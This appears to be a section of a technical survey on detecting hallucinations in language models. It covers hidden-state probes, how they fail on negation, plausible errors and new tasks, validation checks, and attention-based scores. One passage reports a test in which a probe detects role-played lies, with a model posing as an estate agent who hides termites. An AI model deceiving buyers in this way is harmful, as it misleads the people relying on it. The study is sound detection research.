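| 16 | 0.66 | 55.7% | 0.81 | 65.0% |
| 20 | 0.72 | 60.3% | 0.91 | 65.9% |
| 24 | 0.74 | 61.3% | 0.88 | 69.9% |
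| 28 | 0.76 | 63.6% | 0.88 | 71.3% |
| 32 (last) | 0.76 | 61.9% | 0.87 | 70.5% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the probes classified about 70% of the sentences as true, although fewer than half were. The AUROC was better than the accuracy at this threshold suggests, so the threshold was the main problem. Azaria and Mitchell suggest that the probes may classify any plausible sentence as true, or that the truth of generated sentences may be less clear-cut. For example, the judges labelled "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" false, but it is true in winter.

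The training data make the first explanation likely. Swapping values between rows often produces absurd statements, such as one about a whale that digs for termites. A threshold that separates these absurd statements from true ones may be too lenient for a model's own errors, which tend to be plausible.

Raising the threshold for all text would make the probe reject some true statements. Azaria and Mitchell list the 28th-layer probe's output for 17 further short statements, ten of them true. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies 16 correctly. With 0.88, the threshold that suited the generated sentences, it would reject five of the ten true ones, including "Harry Potter is an imaginary figure". The threshold therefore has to come from labelled examples of the text the detector will monitor.

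Even with the better threshold, the probe was much less accurate than the March 2023 version of GPT-4, a stronger model that saw only the text and judged 84.4% of the 245 sentences correctly. However, the probe used a small model from 2022, and the results for Llama-2-7B suggest that a probe on a better model might do better.

### Which layer to read

Azaria and Mitchell expected the best layer to come before the last, because early layers represent lower-level features of the text and the last layer is used mainly to select the next token. The results on written statements fit this. The classifier for Llama-2-7B did best with layer 16, the earliest tested, so an earlier layer might have worked better.

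The best layer for OPT-6.7B moved from the 20th on written statements to the 28th on generated sentences. Azaria and Mitchell have no explanation for the change. They call the 28th layer's lead statistically significant, but with about 170 test sentences, the sampling error is larger than the differences between layers 24, 28 and 32. It is safer to conclude only that these three layers did better than layers 16 and 20 on this text.

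*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) probed every layer of four Mistral and Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Middle to later layers often worked best, but the best layer depends on the model and the text, so it should be chosen on validation answers. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces knowledge from training data to a model's outputs, chooses the layer for SAPLMA by the highest AUROC on a separate development set. The search takes little compute because one pass through the model produces the hidden states of all layers. For a model the size of Llama-2-7B, storing one token's 32 hidden states for each answer, at two bytes per number, takes about 260 kilobytes per answer, or 1.3 gigabytes for 5,000 answers.

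Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, tested SAPLMA on a middle, an upper-middle and the final layer of four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the probes on about 18,500 answers per model to public question sets and tested them on three versions of MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. All 36 average AUROCs were between 0.493 and 0.506, where 0.5 is chance level, so the results are not useful for comparing layers. On the multiple-choice version of standard MMLU, the probes' accuracy was close to the share of answers that were correct, as it would be for a detector that accepts nearly every answer.

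These results don't favour any layer, and they are weak evidence against SAPLMA. The team's own detector, CCPS, used the same training and test questions and reached 0.66 to 0.83. It nudges the final hidden state in the direction that makes the chosen token less likely, measures how the model's predictions change, and passes 75 such measurements to a small classifier. The final layer therefore contained usable information about these answers. Unfamiliar questions may have hurt SAPLMA, but scores so consistently at chance suggest that the training failed. It ran for 10,000 steps with 32 answers each, or about 17 epochs instead of the original five, and used different optimiser settings. A useful first check after a score of 0.50 is whether the probe can separate correct from incorrect answers in a held-out part of its training data.

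### Which token to read

The last token's hidden state is the natural input for the classifier because attention lets it draw on the whole answer. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), a study of 12 models, calls the last token the most common choice in earlier work. But the last token may come many words after the part that determines whether the answer is correct, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city…".

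Orgad and colleagues call such words the *exact answer tokens*. Changing them would change whether the answer is correct. They let the models answer freely, excluded refusals, labelled most answers with automatic rules, and trained linear probes on each model's own answers. The table gives AUROC for the two instruction-tuned models on trivia and mathematics questions. For each position, the probe used the layer that performed best on validation answers.

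| Signal | Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | Mistral-7B, maths | Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit among exact answer tokens | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Probe at end of question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe at last token of answer | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe at last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Moving the probe to the exact answer raised the AUROC by 0.13 to 0.18 in three of the four columns, but by only 0.02 for Llama on TriviaQA. The lowest logit, which needs no probe, also had a higher AUROC in all four columns when taken over the exact answer alone instead of the whole answer. On mathematics with Llama, this exact-answer score had a higher AUROC than the probe at the last token.

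Orgad and colleagues gave an instruction-tuned model a few examples and had it extract the exact answer. This adds a model call and a possible source of error, but it takes less computation than sampling ten more answers. It is hardly worth doing for replies such as "Google began in 1998", which already end with the answer.

A probe at the end of the question runs before the model has generated anything, so it can flag questions the model will probably get wrong. It can't tell correct from incorrect answers sampled for the same question, because it reads the same hidden state for all of them. Averaging hidden states over the whole answer avoids the extraction step, but Orgad and colleagues argue that it can miss the decisive detail. Their main comparison includes no averaged probe, so it is unclear how much accuracy averaging loses.

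### Linear or non-linear, one layer or all

A linear probe drops SAPLMA's three intermediate layers and computes $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, it has 4,097 parameters, so it trains quickly and is less able to memorise a small set of labels. SAPLMA's larger network can learn patterns that a linear probe can't, in which the effect of one number in the hidden state depends on another.

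In the toy example, a linear probe with the weights (1, −1, 0.5) and a bias of −0.9 gives 0.73, the same as the network, because the network's other unit contributes nothing. For the hidden state (−0.8, 0.5, 1.2), that unit is active, and the network gives 0.007 while the linear probe gives 0.17. Finding out whether such differences help requires testing on labelled answers.

*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) compares both kinds of probe on the last layer with its own method, CLAP, which uses every layer. CLAP takes the last token's hidden state at each layer, reduces it to 128 numbers and treats the resulting vectors as a sequence. A small transformer then learns how much weight to give each layer and predicts whether the answer is a hallucination. The "attention" in the method's name is this transformer's attention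 over the layers. CLAP doesn't use the language model's own attention weights.

The next table shows AUROCs averaged over five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. As in the original SelfCheckGPT test, the models generated the main answers at temperature 0 and the samples at temperature 1.

| Probe | Trained and tested on main answers | Trained on main answers, tested on samples | Trained on both, tested on samples |
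|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last layer | 0.775 | 0.770 | 0.830 |
| Non-linear, last layer | 0.778 | 0.774 | 0.835 |
| CLAP, all layers | 0.788 | 0.779 | 0.845 |

The non-linear probe gains less than 0.01 over the linear one, and CLAP adds at most about 0.01 more, so a linear probe is a sensible starting point. The comparison may understate what a single layer can do, since the last layer is often not the best. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the newest of the five models, a score based on token probabilities beat all the probes, including CLAP, for main answers.

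CLAP's gain may not come from attention over layers either. Suresh and colleagues also tested a simpler probe that reduces each layer's vector to 128 numbers, joins the reduced vectors end to end and feeds them to a linear classifier. On Llama-7B, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.827 on TriviaQA and 0.870 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.820 and 0.866 for the larger version of CLAP. The main evidence for CLAP comes from tests on data unlike its training data, where single-layer probes often fail.

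### Which answers to train on

Statements built from tables are easy to produce and have clear labels. Half of them can be made false, and the same set works for any model. They also suit Azaria and Mitchell's question of whether a model represents truth independently of topic. For a working detector, the model's own answers are better training data. Azaria and Mitchell expected much higher accuracy from training on generated sentences, but avoided it because a probe could then learn which types of sentence the model tends to get wrong.

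The results in Suresh and colleagues' table support training probes on the kind of answers that users will see. For all three probes, adding samples to the training data raised the AUROC on samples by about 0.06, far more than switching probes did. Part of this gain may come from having more data, because each question then contributed nine or eleven training answers instead of one.

Suresh and colleagues labelled answers to the factual questions by word overlap, with a cut-off of 0.3. A probe trained on such labels can learn to detect long answers instead of wrong ones. They also counted refusals as hallucinations, though refusals were a small share of the answers to the factual questions.

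A classifier trained on samples can also judge a replacement answer. In tests on three 7-billion-parameter models and two question sets, 42% of the main answers were correct. If every answer that CLAP flagged had been withheld, users would have seen correct answers to 33% of the questions, wrong answers to 15% and no answer to 52%. Suresh and colleagues then replaced each flagged answer with one from a different decoding method and withheld it only if CLAP flagged the replacement too. This raised the share of correct answers to 48% and the share of wrong answers to 25%, and lowered the share withheld to 27%.

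### Learning semantic entropy from a hidden state

Collecting correctness labels takes most of the effort in training a probe. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids them by training a linear probe to predict whether sampled answers to a question would vary in meaning. For each training question, the method samples several answers, computes their semantic entropy, and labels the question "high" or "low" according to a cut-off. The probe learns to predict that label from a hidden state.

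If the cut-off is 0.5 nats, the question about when Google began is labelled "high" because its semantic entropy is 0.95 nats. Training on 2,000 questions with ten samples each requires generating 20,000 answers once, but the detector needs no further samples when it is in use. The probe can also read the hidden state just before the answer begins, in which case it needs no generated answer.

The labels limit what the probe can learn. If the model repeats the same false answer in all ten samples, the training label is "low", so the probe learns to treat that error as safe. A probe trained on correctness labels could learn to flag that error.

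*Semantic Entropy Probes* claims advantages over probes that predict correctness directly. Suresh and colleagues found that CLAP, which does predict correctness, outperformed semantic entropy probes even on unfamiliar data, with an AUROC 15% to 45% higher depending on the model. These gains are relative, so a large percentage doesn't by itself mean that the better probe is reliable. For instance, a 15% gain over a score of 0.50 would bring it to 0.575.

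### Scoring each token of a long answer

SAPLMA gives one score per statement, and Azaria and Mitchell collected the activations for each sentence separately. In a long answer, the hidden state at the end of the fifth sentence also contains information from the first four, some of which may be false. They suggested subtracting the previous sentence's final hidden state from the current sentence's and training the probe on the difference, but they didn't test this.

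*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trains a probe to score individual tokens instead. The training labels mark entities, such as the name of a person or product, as supported or hallucinated. The probe can flag an invented name in a legal text while the model is still writing, without drawing more samples or searching for sources.

The method works on models with up to 70 billion parameters, ten times the size of those in the original SAPLMA test. On two sets of long answers, LongFact and HealthBench, linear probes did far better than uncertainty-based scores. LoRA, which trains small additional matrices inside the language model, improved results further. By Khanmohammadi and colleagues' count, a typical LoRA setting adds 4.2 million weights to an 8-billion-parameter model, about a thousand times as many as a linear probe. LoRA also changes the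 model's internal calculations, so a user who wants to keep the text the same would have to run the original model separately.

Entities are easier to label than whole claims, but they don't cover every error. For example, the claim that a drug is safe during pregnancy may be false even if the drug exists and its name is right. The probes did detect wrong answers in mathematical reasoning without being trained on such answers, which suggests they learnt to do more than recognise invented names.

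## Where hidden-layer classifiers fail

A probe learns whatever separates the true examples from the false ones in its training data, which may not be truth. If a model answers questions about cities well and questions about sport badly, a probe can score well by detecting which questions are about sport. It can also rely on odd wording, or on signs that the model has read little about the subject. Testing on a held-out part of the same data doesn't expose these shortcuts, because they work there too. Exposing them requires test data in which the suspected shortcut is no longer correlated with truth.

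### Negated statements

Azaria and Mitchell trained SAPLMA only on affirmative statements. Inserting "not" into "The city of Bhopal is in India" makes the statement false without changing any other word, so a probe that responds to the pairing of Bhopal and India would rate both versions as true. Levinstein and Herrmann tested SAPLMA on negated statements in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), and Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler report in *Truth is Universal* (2024) that the classifier failed to generalise to them. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that it had learnt a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not beyond it.

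Bürger and colleagues traced the failure to two directions in the hidden states. A direction is a set of weights, like those of a linear probe, and a hidden state's position along it is the weighted sum of its numbers. Along the general truth direction $t_G$, true statements lie above false ones with or without a negation. Along the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$, true statements lie above false ones if they are affirmative and below them if they are negated. The hidden state of a statement is then approximately

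$$\hat{a} = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average hidden state for statements of that topic and form, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one.

Suppose the hidden state consists of two numbers, one along each direction, and $\mu$ is zero. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns to add the two numbers, because both are useful.

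| Statement | Truth | Hidden state | Sum of both numbers | First number only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal is in India | True | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Bhopal is in Peru | False | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| Bhopal is not in Peru | True | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| Bhopal is not in India | False | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |

The sum perfectly separates true from false affirmative statements but can't separate negated ones at all. If the second number were twice as large and the probe gave it twice the weight, the true negated statement would score 1 − 4 = −3 and the false one 3, so the probe would rank the false statement above the true one. An AUROC well below 0.5 on negated statements is therefore a sign that the probe relies mainly on the polarity-sensitive direction.

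Bürger and colleagues estimated the general and polarity-sensitive directions from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using six sets of statements and their negations. Four of the sets came from Azaria and Mitchell's data. They held out one topic at a time for testing. The general direction had an AUROC close to 1 on both affirmative and negated statements, while the polarity-sensitive direction had an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. They found the same two-dimensional pattern in five other models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

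The solution is mostly to change the training data. Ordinary logistic regression trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements was 94.6% accurate on unseen topics, compared with 93.9% for Bürger and colleagues' classifier, which estimates the general direction before the threshold. Adding negated statements also helped with statements joined by "and" or "or", and adding joined statements to the training data helped little more.

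Their classifier detected role-played lies with 94% accuracy, against 79% for logistic regression. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites. This result is limited evidence about hallucination because the prompt contains the truth, so the model's false reply doesn't come from missing information. The 94% also covers only the 104 of 208 replies that one author sorted as unambiguous, and accuracy on the 18 ambiguous lies was 59%.

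Bürger and colleagues found two kinds of error that need different treatment. In the set about cities, their classifier got about 200 statements wrong, nearly all of them false statements that it classified as true. The AUROC was still 1.0, so the direction separated true from false statements and only the threshold was off. In the set about inventors, the direction separated them poorly, and a new threshold wouldn't fix that.

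### Negating the question put to the model

A probe can also be applied by asking the model whether its answer is correct and reading the hidden state just before it replies. The question can then be negated, which is a second kind of negation. Changing "Is the proposed answer correct?" to "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" reverses the right reply without changing the proposed answer, and the probe's output may reflect the reply rather than the model's judgment of the answer.

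Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to repair the probe in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*. They show the model the same answer under two different instructions and subtract one hidden state from the other. Since the answer is the same, the difference must come from the instruction. Over many answers, these differences concentrate in a few directions, typically eight, which the method removes from the probe's weights.

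The two-number example shows why this needs no labels. Suppose a correct answer gives (1, 1) under "correct?" and (1, −1) under "incorrect?", while a wrong answer gives (−1, −1) and (−1, 1). The differences are (0, 2) and (0, −2). Both lie along the second axis, and we can see this without knowing which answer was correct. Once that axis is removed, a probe can use only the first number, so it gives each answer the same score under both questions.

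The table shows mean AUROCs over 14 pairings of a model and a question set. The four models have 7 to 14 billion parameters, and each judged its own answers. The original probe was trained on labelled answers under the first instruction only. The last column gives results for a new probe trained on labels for that row's instruction.

| Instruction | Model's own reply | Original probe | Repaired probe | Newly trained probe |
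|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct?", Yes or No | 0.788 | 0.815 | 0.818 | 0.815 |
| "Incorrect?", Yes or No | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| Reply "No" if correct, "Yes" if incorrect | 0.617 | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 |
| Reply "False" if correct, "True" if incorrect | 0.593 | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 |

The averages hide some cases where the probe's ranking was reversed. For Qwen2.5-14B on TriviaQA, the original probe's AUROC was 0.174 under the negated question, and the repair raised it to 0.829.

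The repair works for the problem it addresses, but a practitioner who writes the judgment question can avoid it by always asking whether the answer is correct. Reading an earlier layer also avoids most of the problem. Halfway through the models' layers, an unrepaired probe had an AUROC of 0.786 under the ordinary question and 0.783 under the negated one. The repair is more useful when the instructions vary and the practitioner can't control them.

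Only the search for the directions to remove is label-free. The probe still needs training on answers labelled correct or incorrect. Jang and colleagues negated the question about the answer, not the answer itself, so their results don't show that the method would repair SAPLMA on negated statements. The method recovers the model's estimate of what is correct, which can be wrong. The repaired probe is also no better than the original under the ordinary question. The results in the table come from training and testing on the same collection of questions, so they don't show that the probe would work on another task.

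Jang and colleagues also varied the strength of their linear probe's regularisation, which penalises large weights. Two settings both gave an AUROC of 0.84 under the ordinary instruction. When the model had to reply "B" for correct and "A" for incorrect, the more strongly regularised probe reached 0.81 and the other 0.75. With almost no regularisation, the figure fell to 0.62. Validation answers in the ordinary format would not have shown the difference between the first two settings, so stronger regularisation is the safer choice for any linear probe when settings tie.

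### Plausible errors and the model's own answers

Many of the false statements in SAPLMA's training data were absurd because they were made by random swaps between rows of a table. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) closely reproduced the original results and then replaced the absurd statements with plausible ones.

For each true statement, they substituted every alternative value from the table and had the model compute each version's perplexity. They kept a fact only if the true version was among the most probable tenth, as a sign that the model knew it. They then drew a false version from those with a perplexity less than 10% above the true version's.

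Their second test used answers that the models generated themselves. Each model answered every TriviaQA question ten times, GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers, and the team kept only the questions that the model got right about half the time. The questions came from 14 quiz websites. The team trained a probe on answers to questions from 13 of the sites and tested it on the remaining one, leaving out each site in turn.

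The table shows average accuracy. Guessing would be right about half the time. The first three rows cover the five topics built from tables.

| Test data | Training data | Llama-2-7B, layer 16 | OPT-6.7B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original statements | Original statements | 83.2% | 71.9% |
| Plausible statements | Original statements | 74.5% | 64.8% |
| Plausible statements | Plausible statements | 76.9% | 64.0% |
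| Model's own answers | Model's own answers | 59.4% | 58.3% |

The original probes scored seven to nine percentage points lower on plausible errors, and training on plausible statements recovered little of that loss. They still did much better than chance, even though the false statements often had a lower perplexity than the true ones. A detector that flagged improbable sentences would have failed on such pairs, so the probes must have used something other than sentence probability.

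The probes lost most of their ability to tell true from false when tested on the models' own answers. Choosing a new threshold didn't help, which suggests that the probes ranked the answers badly. Servedio and colleagues found similar results with questions from SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA, and suggest that open-domain questions lead to more nuanced claims than the original data contain.

The choice of questions is another possible explanation. Recognising hard questions helps a detector a lot in an ordinary collection, but it didn't help in this test because every question had both right and wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 80% of the answers right in one half of a collection and 20% in the other. A detector that only recognises which half a question belongs to ranks 64% of the pairs of false and true answers correctly, ranks 4% incorrectly and ties on the other 32%. Counting each tie as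 half, its AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, although it uses no information about the individual answers.

Real probes have this kind of information. Orgad and colleagues' probe at the end of the question could predict errors before the model had written any answer. A probe with an AUROC of 0.80 on ordinary questions may therefore help little in choosing between two answers to the same question, though it can still help decide which questions to send to a person.

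Servedio and colleagues' test is also harder than everyday use, because it leaves out questions that a model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Both models tested are small and date from 2022 and 2023. The result is good evidence that SAPLMA's success on written statements doesn't automatically carry over, but weaker evidence of how well a probe would do on a current model.

### Recall or truth

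A probe might also detect whether the model is recalling something it has learnt. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) state in the subtitle of *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that internal states mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness. Jang and colleagues cite the paper among those showing that signals of truth don't always carry over to new settings.

The two explanations predict the same results on most test data. A model that has often read that Bhopal is in India can recall that link but has no comparable link to recall between Bhopal and Peru, so a probe that detects recall would separate these statements as well as one that detects truth. It would also flag an invented birthplace for a little-known chemist, because the model has no memory linking the two. Even the plausible false statements in Servedio and colleagues' first test can't show which explanation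 is right, since the model may have learnt the true version and not the false one.

The explanations lead to different predictions when the model has learnt something false. If the claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon appeared often in its training data, a probe that detects recall would classify the claim as true, while one that detects truth would classify it as false. Tan and colleagues' results fit the recall explanation, because their probes were worse at detecting errors that a model repeats in every sample than errors that vary. This support is indirect, because some repeated errors may not be learnt misconceptions.

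This matters most to anyone who wants a probe to catch the errors that SelfCheckGPT misses. Both methods would then fail on the same popular misconceptions, and combining them would help less than one would expect from their different designs. Researchers can test this by collecting false answers that the model repeats in every sample and measuring the probe's AUROC on only these and the correct answers. If it falls towards 0.5, the probe adds little on the errors that sampling misses.

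### Changed wording

Levinstein and Herrmann trained a probe on one kind of text and tested it on another. A probe may fail this test because it learnt the wrong feature or because the model's hidden states no longer separate true from false on the new text. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tried to isolate the second cause by training and testing their probes on text altered in the same way.

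They altered statements and question-answer pairs from four collections, including Azaria and Mitchell's. The changes were one to five typing errors, stray punctuation, inverted word order like that of the film character Yoda, machine translation into French and Spanish, and negation. They trained SAPLMA's network, a linear probe and a prompting method on ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each altered version, they compared the AUROC with the text's average perplexity, which indicates how unusual the text is for the model.

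All three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Haller and colleagues mixed the topics across training and test data, so this figure is not comparable with SAPLMA's results on unseen topics. The AUROC fell as typing errors and changes to punctuation and word order made the statements more unusual. On MMLU, it fell at a similar rate for questions the model answered correctly, so a correct answer didn't mean the hidden states were robust.

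Negation did not worsen either probe's performance in this test, which agrees with Bürger and colleagues' account. In the two-number example, a probe trained only on negated statements would subtract the second number from the first and separate the true ones from the false ones perfectly. The two numbers contain the information needed to classify negated statements, but a probe trained on affirmative statements combines them in the wrong way.

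Two studies got different results on translated statements. Haller and colleagues found that French and Spanish versions reduced the AUROC more than expected from their perplexity, while Bürger and colleagues' classifier, trained only on English, lost just a few percentage points of accuracy on German. The studies used closely related models, but a native speaker checked all the German statements, whereas the French and Spanish ones came from a machine translation model. Translation errors may therefore explain part of the drop in AUROC. Practitioners who use a classifier in several languages should test it in each one.

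Haller and colleagues' figures don't fully support their summary. They report that separation degrades for every model, but the slopes for SAPLMA's network on Gemma-3-4B are so small that their margins of error include zero or come right up to it. They also call the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, the least robust because its AUROC falls most steeply as perplexity rises. They describe these slopes as standardised, but a standardised slope with one predictor can't be steeper than −1, and several are, including one of −5.30. If the slopes depend on each model's own range of perplexity, a model with lower perplexity on all the text would have a steeper slope for the same loss of AUROC.

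Some of the changes can also alter the facts. A typing error in an atomic number may make a true statement false while its label stays the same. A hallucination detector usually checks text that the model wrote, which rarely contains typing errors or stray punctuation. Rewording is a more realistic risk, for example when a new system prompt makes answers more formal. Haller and colleagues didn't test natural paraphrases because they are difficult to generate reliably at scale.

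### A different task

Changing the task alters the topic, the wording, the length of the answers and the kind of error at once. Vazhentsev and colleagues measured the effect with Llama-3.1-8B on ten datasets covering summaries, translation, factual questions, exam questions and school mathematics. They trained each detector either on the task it would be tested on or only on the other nine datasets.

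The table gives the mean PRR, where 0 is no better than withholding answers at random. MIND and Sheeps also learn from hidden states, LookBackLens learns from attention weights, and Factoscope is another trained detector. RAUQ, the team's own method, combines attention weights with token probabilities. It needs no labels, so its result doesn't depend on the training data.

| Detector | Trained on the test task | Trained on the other nine tasks |
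|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.316 | 0.027 |
| Factoscope | 0.194 | 0.026 |
| MIND | 0.441 | 0.179 |
| Sheeps | 0.511 | 0.221 |
| LookBackLens | 0.495 | 0.166 |
| RAUQ (no training) | 0.432 | 0.432 |

SAPLMA's PRR fell close to zero on most datasets, including translation, where it dropped from 0.548 to −0.029. SAPLMA kept some value on TriviaQA (0.224) and school mathematics (0.152), but its PRR on the other eight datasets stayed between −0.056 and 0.049.

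LookBackLens learns from attention and still lost about two thirds of its PRR, so reading a hidden layer can't be the whole cause of the drop. The common factor is training on labels from other tasks. Pooling nine tasks may even encourage a probe to predict quality by recognising the task, for example if the language model translates well and summarises badly. Recognising the task doesn't help the probe rank answers within a tenth task.

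SAPLMA was also weak on some tasks it had trained on. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, its PRR was −0.002, while Sheeps reached 0.423. The hidden states evidently contained usable information that SAPLMA missed, either because it reads only one vector or because of how it was trained. Sheeps also transferred better to new tasks. A change of task doesn't always lower performance, since Sheeps scored 0.410 on TruthfulQA after training on the other nine sets and 0.349 after training on TruthfulQA itself.

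The comparison comes from the developers of RAUQ and covers only one model, but the trained detectors' losses are too large for details of the set-up to explain. They also agree with Dubanowska and colleagues' results on unfamiliar data. When labelled answers from the same task are available, a trained detector can be the better choice, as Sheeps and LookBackLens were in this comparison, but SAPLMA is hardly worth running without such answers.

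### Checks before relying on a probe

A practitioner can check for each of these shortcuts by changing the test data. Most checks need only a few hundred labelled answers, but that is too few to distinguish small differences from noise. With 100 true and 100 false answers, random scores give an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of tests.

| Check | Score that signals a failure | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
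| Train without one topic and test on it | AUROC far below that on familiar topics | The probe uses features of the training topics |
| Compare right and wrong answers to the same question | AUROC near 0.5 within questions but high overall | The probe recognises hard questions |
| Negate each answer and reverse its label | AUROC near 0.5 or well below it | The probe relies on the polarity-sensitive direction |
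| Paraphrase each answer | The same claim raises an alarm in one wording and not in another | The probe responds to wording |
| Train on other tasks and test on a new one | AUROC near 0.5 or PRR near 0 | The probe uses features of the training tasks |
| Train on shuffled labels | The real probe scores no higher than the shuffled ones | The probe has learnt nothing measurable |

Testing a probe on a topic left out of its training matters even when it separates true from false statements perfectly on one topic. Bürger and colleagues removed both of their truth directions from the hidden states of statements about cities. A new probe trained on what was left could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. Some feature specific to the city statements correlates with truth, and a probe trained only on those statements can use it. Training on equal numbers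 of statements from many topics makes such features less useful.

The negation check works best with short answers that make one claim, because a long answer with several claims has no simple opposite. For example, "Google began in 1998" becomes "Google did not begin in 1998", and its label changes from true to false. The language model must then process the new sentence to produce the hidden state that the probe reads.

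For paraphrases, someone should first check a sample to confirm that the rewordings kept their meaning. AUROC alone can miss a shift in scores. If a more formal style raises every score by 0.2, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but many true answers cross the alarm threshold. The share of answers whose alarm switches on or off after rewording measures this effect directly. For every check in the table, a high AUROC with poor accuracy means the detector needs a new threshold, while a low AUROC means it needs different training data or should be replaced.

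On a new task, the probe should also beat perplexity and answer length, which need no training.

The shuffled-label check trains the probe on randomly reassigned labels and tests it against the correct ones. The average AUROC should be about 0.5, but a single run can score well above or below that by chance, so the check needs at least 20 repetitions. If the average stays clearly above 0.5, the evaluation probably contains a mistake, such as labels that were not properly shuffled.

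A probe can pass this check without having learnt truth. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and every feature, including topic and length, so a probe that only detects long answers will still beat the shuffled probes. Shuffling the labels within each topic is more informative, because each topic keeps its share of false answers. In the earlier example, 80% of answers were right in one half of the collection and 20% in the other, so a probe trained on labels shuffled within each half could still reach an accuracy of 0.80. If the real probe reaches 0.82, nearly all of its success may come from recognising the topic.

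The obvious repair for a failed check is to add that type of example to the training data, and this worked for negation. The next test should then use a type that is still absent from training, because a probe trained on negated answers will probably pass the negation check even if it would fail on other unfamiliar kinds of answers.

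## Reading uncertainty from changes in attention

Attention weights are the other internal signal that white-box access provides. The model computes them for every answer, so a detector that uses them needs no extra samples. Deciding which weights matter is hard because the same change in attention can accompany a correct answer in one head and a wrong answer in another.

Four methods compute a score directly from these attention weights, whereas SAR and Contextualized Sequence Likelihood count some tokens' probabilities more than others.

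| Method | What it measures | What counts as a warning | Needs labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAUQ | Attention to the preceding token, combined with token probability | Low attention together with low probability | No |
| Lookback Lens | Attention to the supplied text relative to the model's own words | A pattern across heads, learnt from examples | Yes |
| Attention divergence | How far each head's attention is from uniform | A pattern across heads, learnt from examples | Yes |
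| SinkProbe | How much attention collects on a few tokens | A pattern across heads, learnt from examples | Yes |

The three methods that need labels all train a logistic regression on measurements from every head. RAUQ uses a fixed rule instead.

### RAUQ: attention to the preceding token

RAUQ stands for "Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification". Vazhentsev and colleagues illustrate the idea behind it by asking Llama-3.1 8B what Henry VIII is holding in his portrait. The correct answer is gloves and a dagger, but the model's answer mentioned a falcon. One attention head in layer 29 gave the preceding token a fairly large weight for most of the answer, but this weight dropped sharply at "falcon".

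The same head position doesn't work in every layer or model, so the method needs a way to find useful heads. Vazhentsev and colleagues compared attention in correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions. The difference was clear in the head that gave the preceding token the most weight on average, but averaging over all the heads in a layer largely hid it. Weights on tokens more than two places back hardly differed.

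Their explanation is that attention to the preceding token keeps a text locally coherent, while a hallucinating model relies more on general patterns of what tends to come next. This is an interpretation of a correlation, and attention could also shift elsewhere for harmless reasons, such as retrieving a name from the prompt.

RAUQ first picks one head in each middle layer, namely the one with the highest average attention to the preceding token over the whole answer. Let $a_i$ be that head's weight on the token before token $i$, and $p_i$ the probability of token $i$. The confidence in each token is then

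$$c_1 = p_1, \qquad c_i = \alpha\, p_i + (1-\alpha)\, a_i\, c_{i-1}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the token's own probability counts. The term $c_{i-1}$ carries doubt forward. A model that has just written a doubtful name may continue with great certainty, and the formula keeps the later tokens from looking as safe as their probabilities suggest.

The score for layer $l$ is the average negative logarithm of the confidences over the $N$ tokens of the answer, and the final score is the highest over the middle layers:

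$$u = \max_l \left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln c_i\right)$$

The next table compares two layers for a three-token answer, with $\alpha$ set to 0.2. Attention to the preceding token drops at the last token in one layer and stays at 0.7 in the other.

| Token | Probability | Attention, with a drop | Confidence, with a drop | Confidence, no drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | – | 0.9 | 0.9 |
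| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.664 | 0.664 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.664 = 0.173 | 0.492 |

The score is 0.76 with the drop and 0.41 without it. A perplexity score, which uses only the probabilities, would be 0.28 in both cases. If these were the only two layers, RAUQ would output 0.76.

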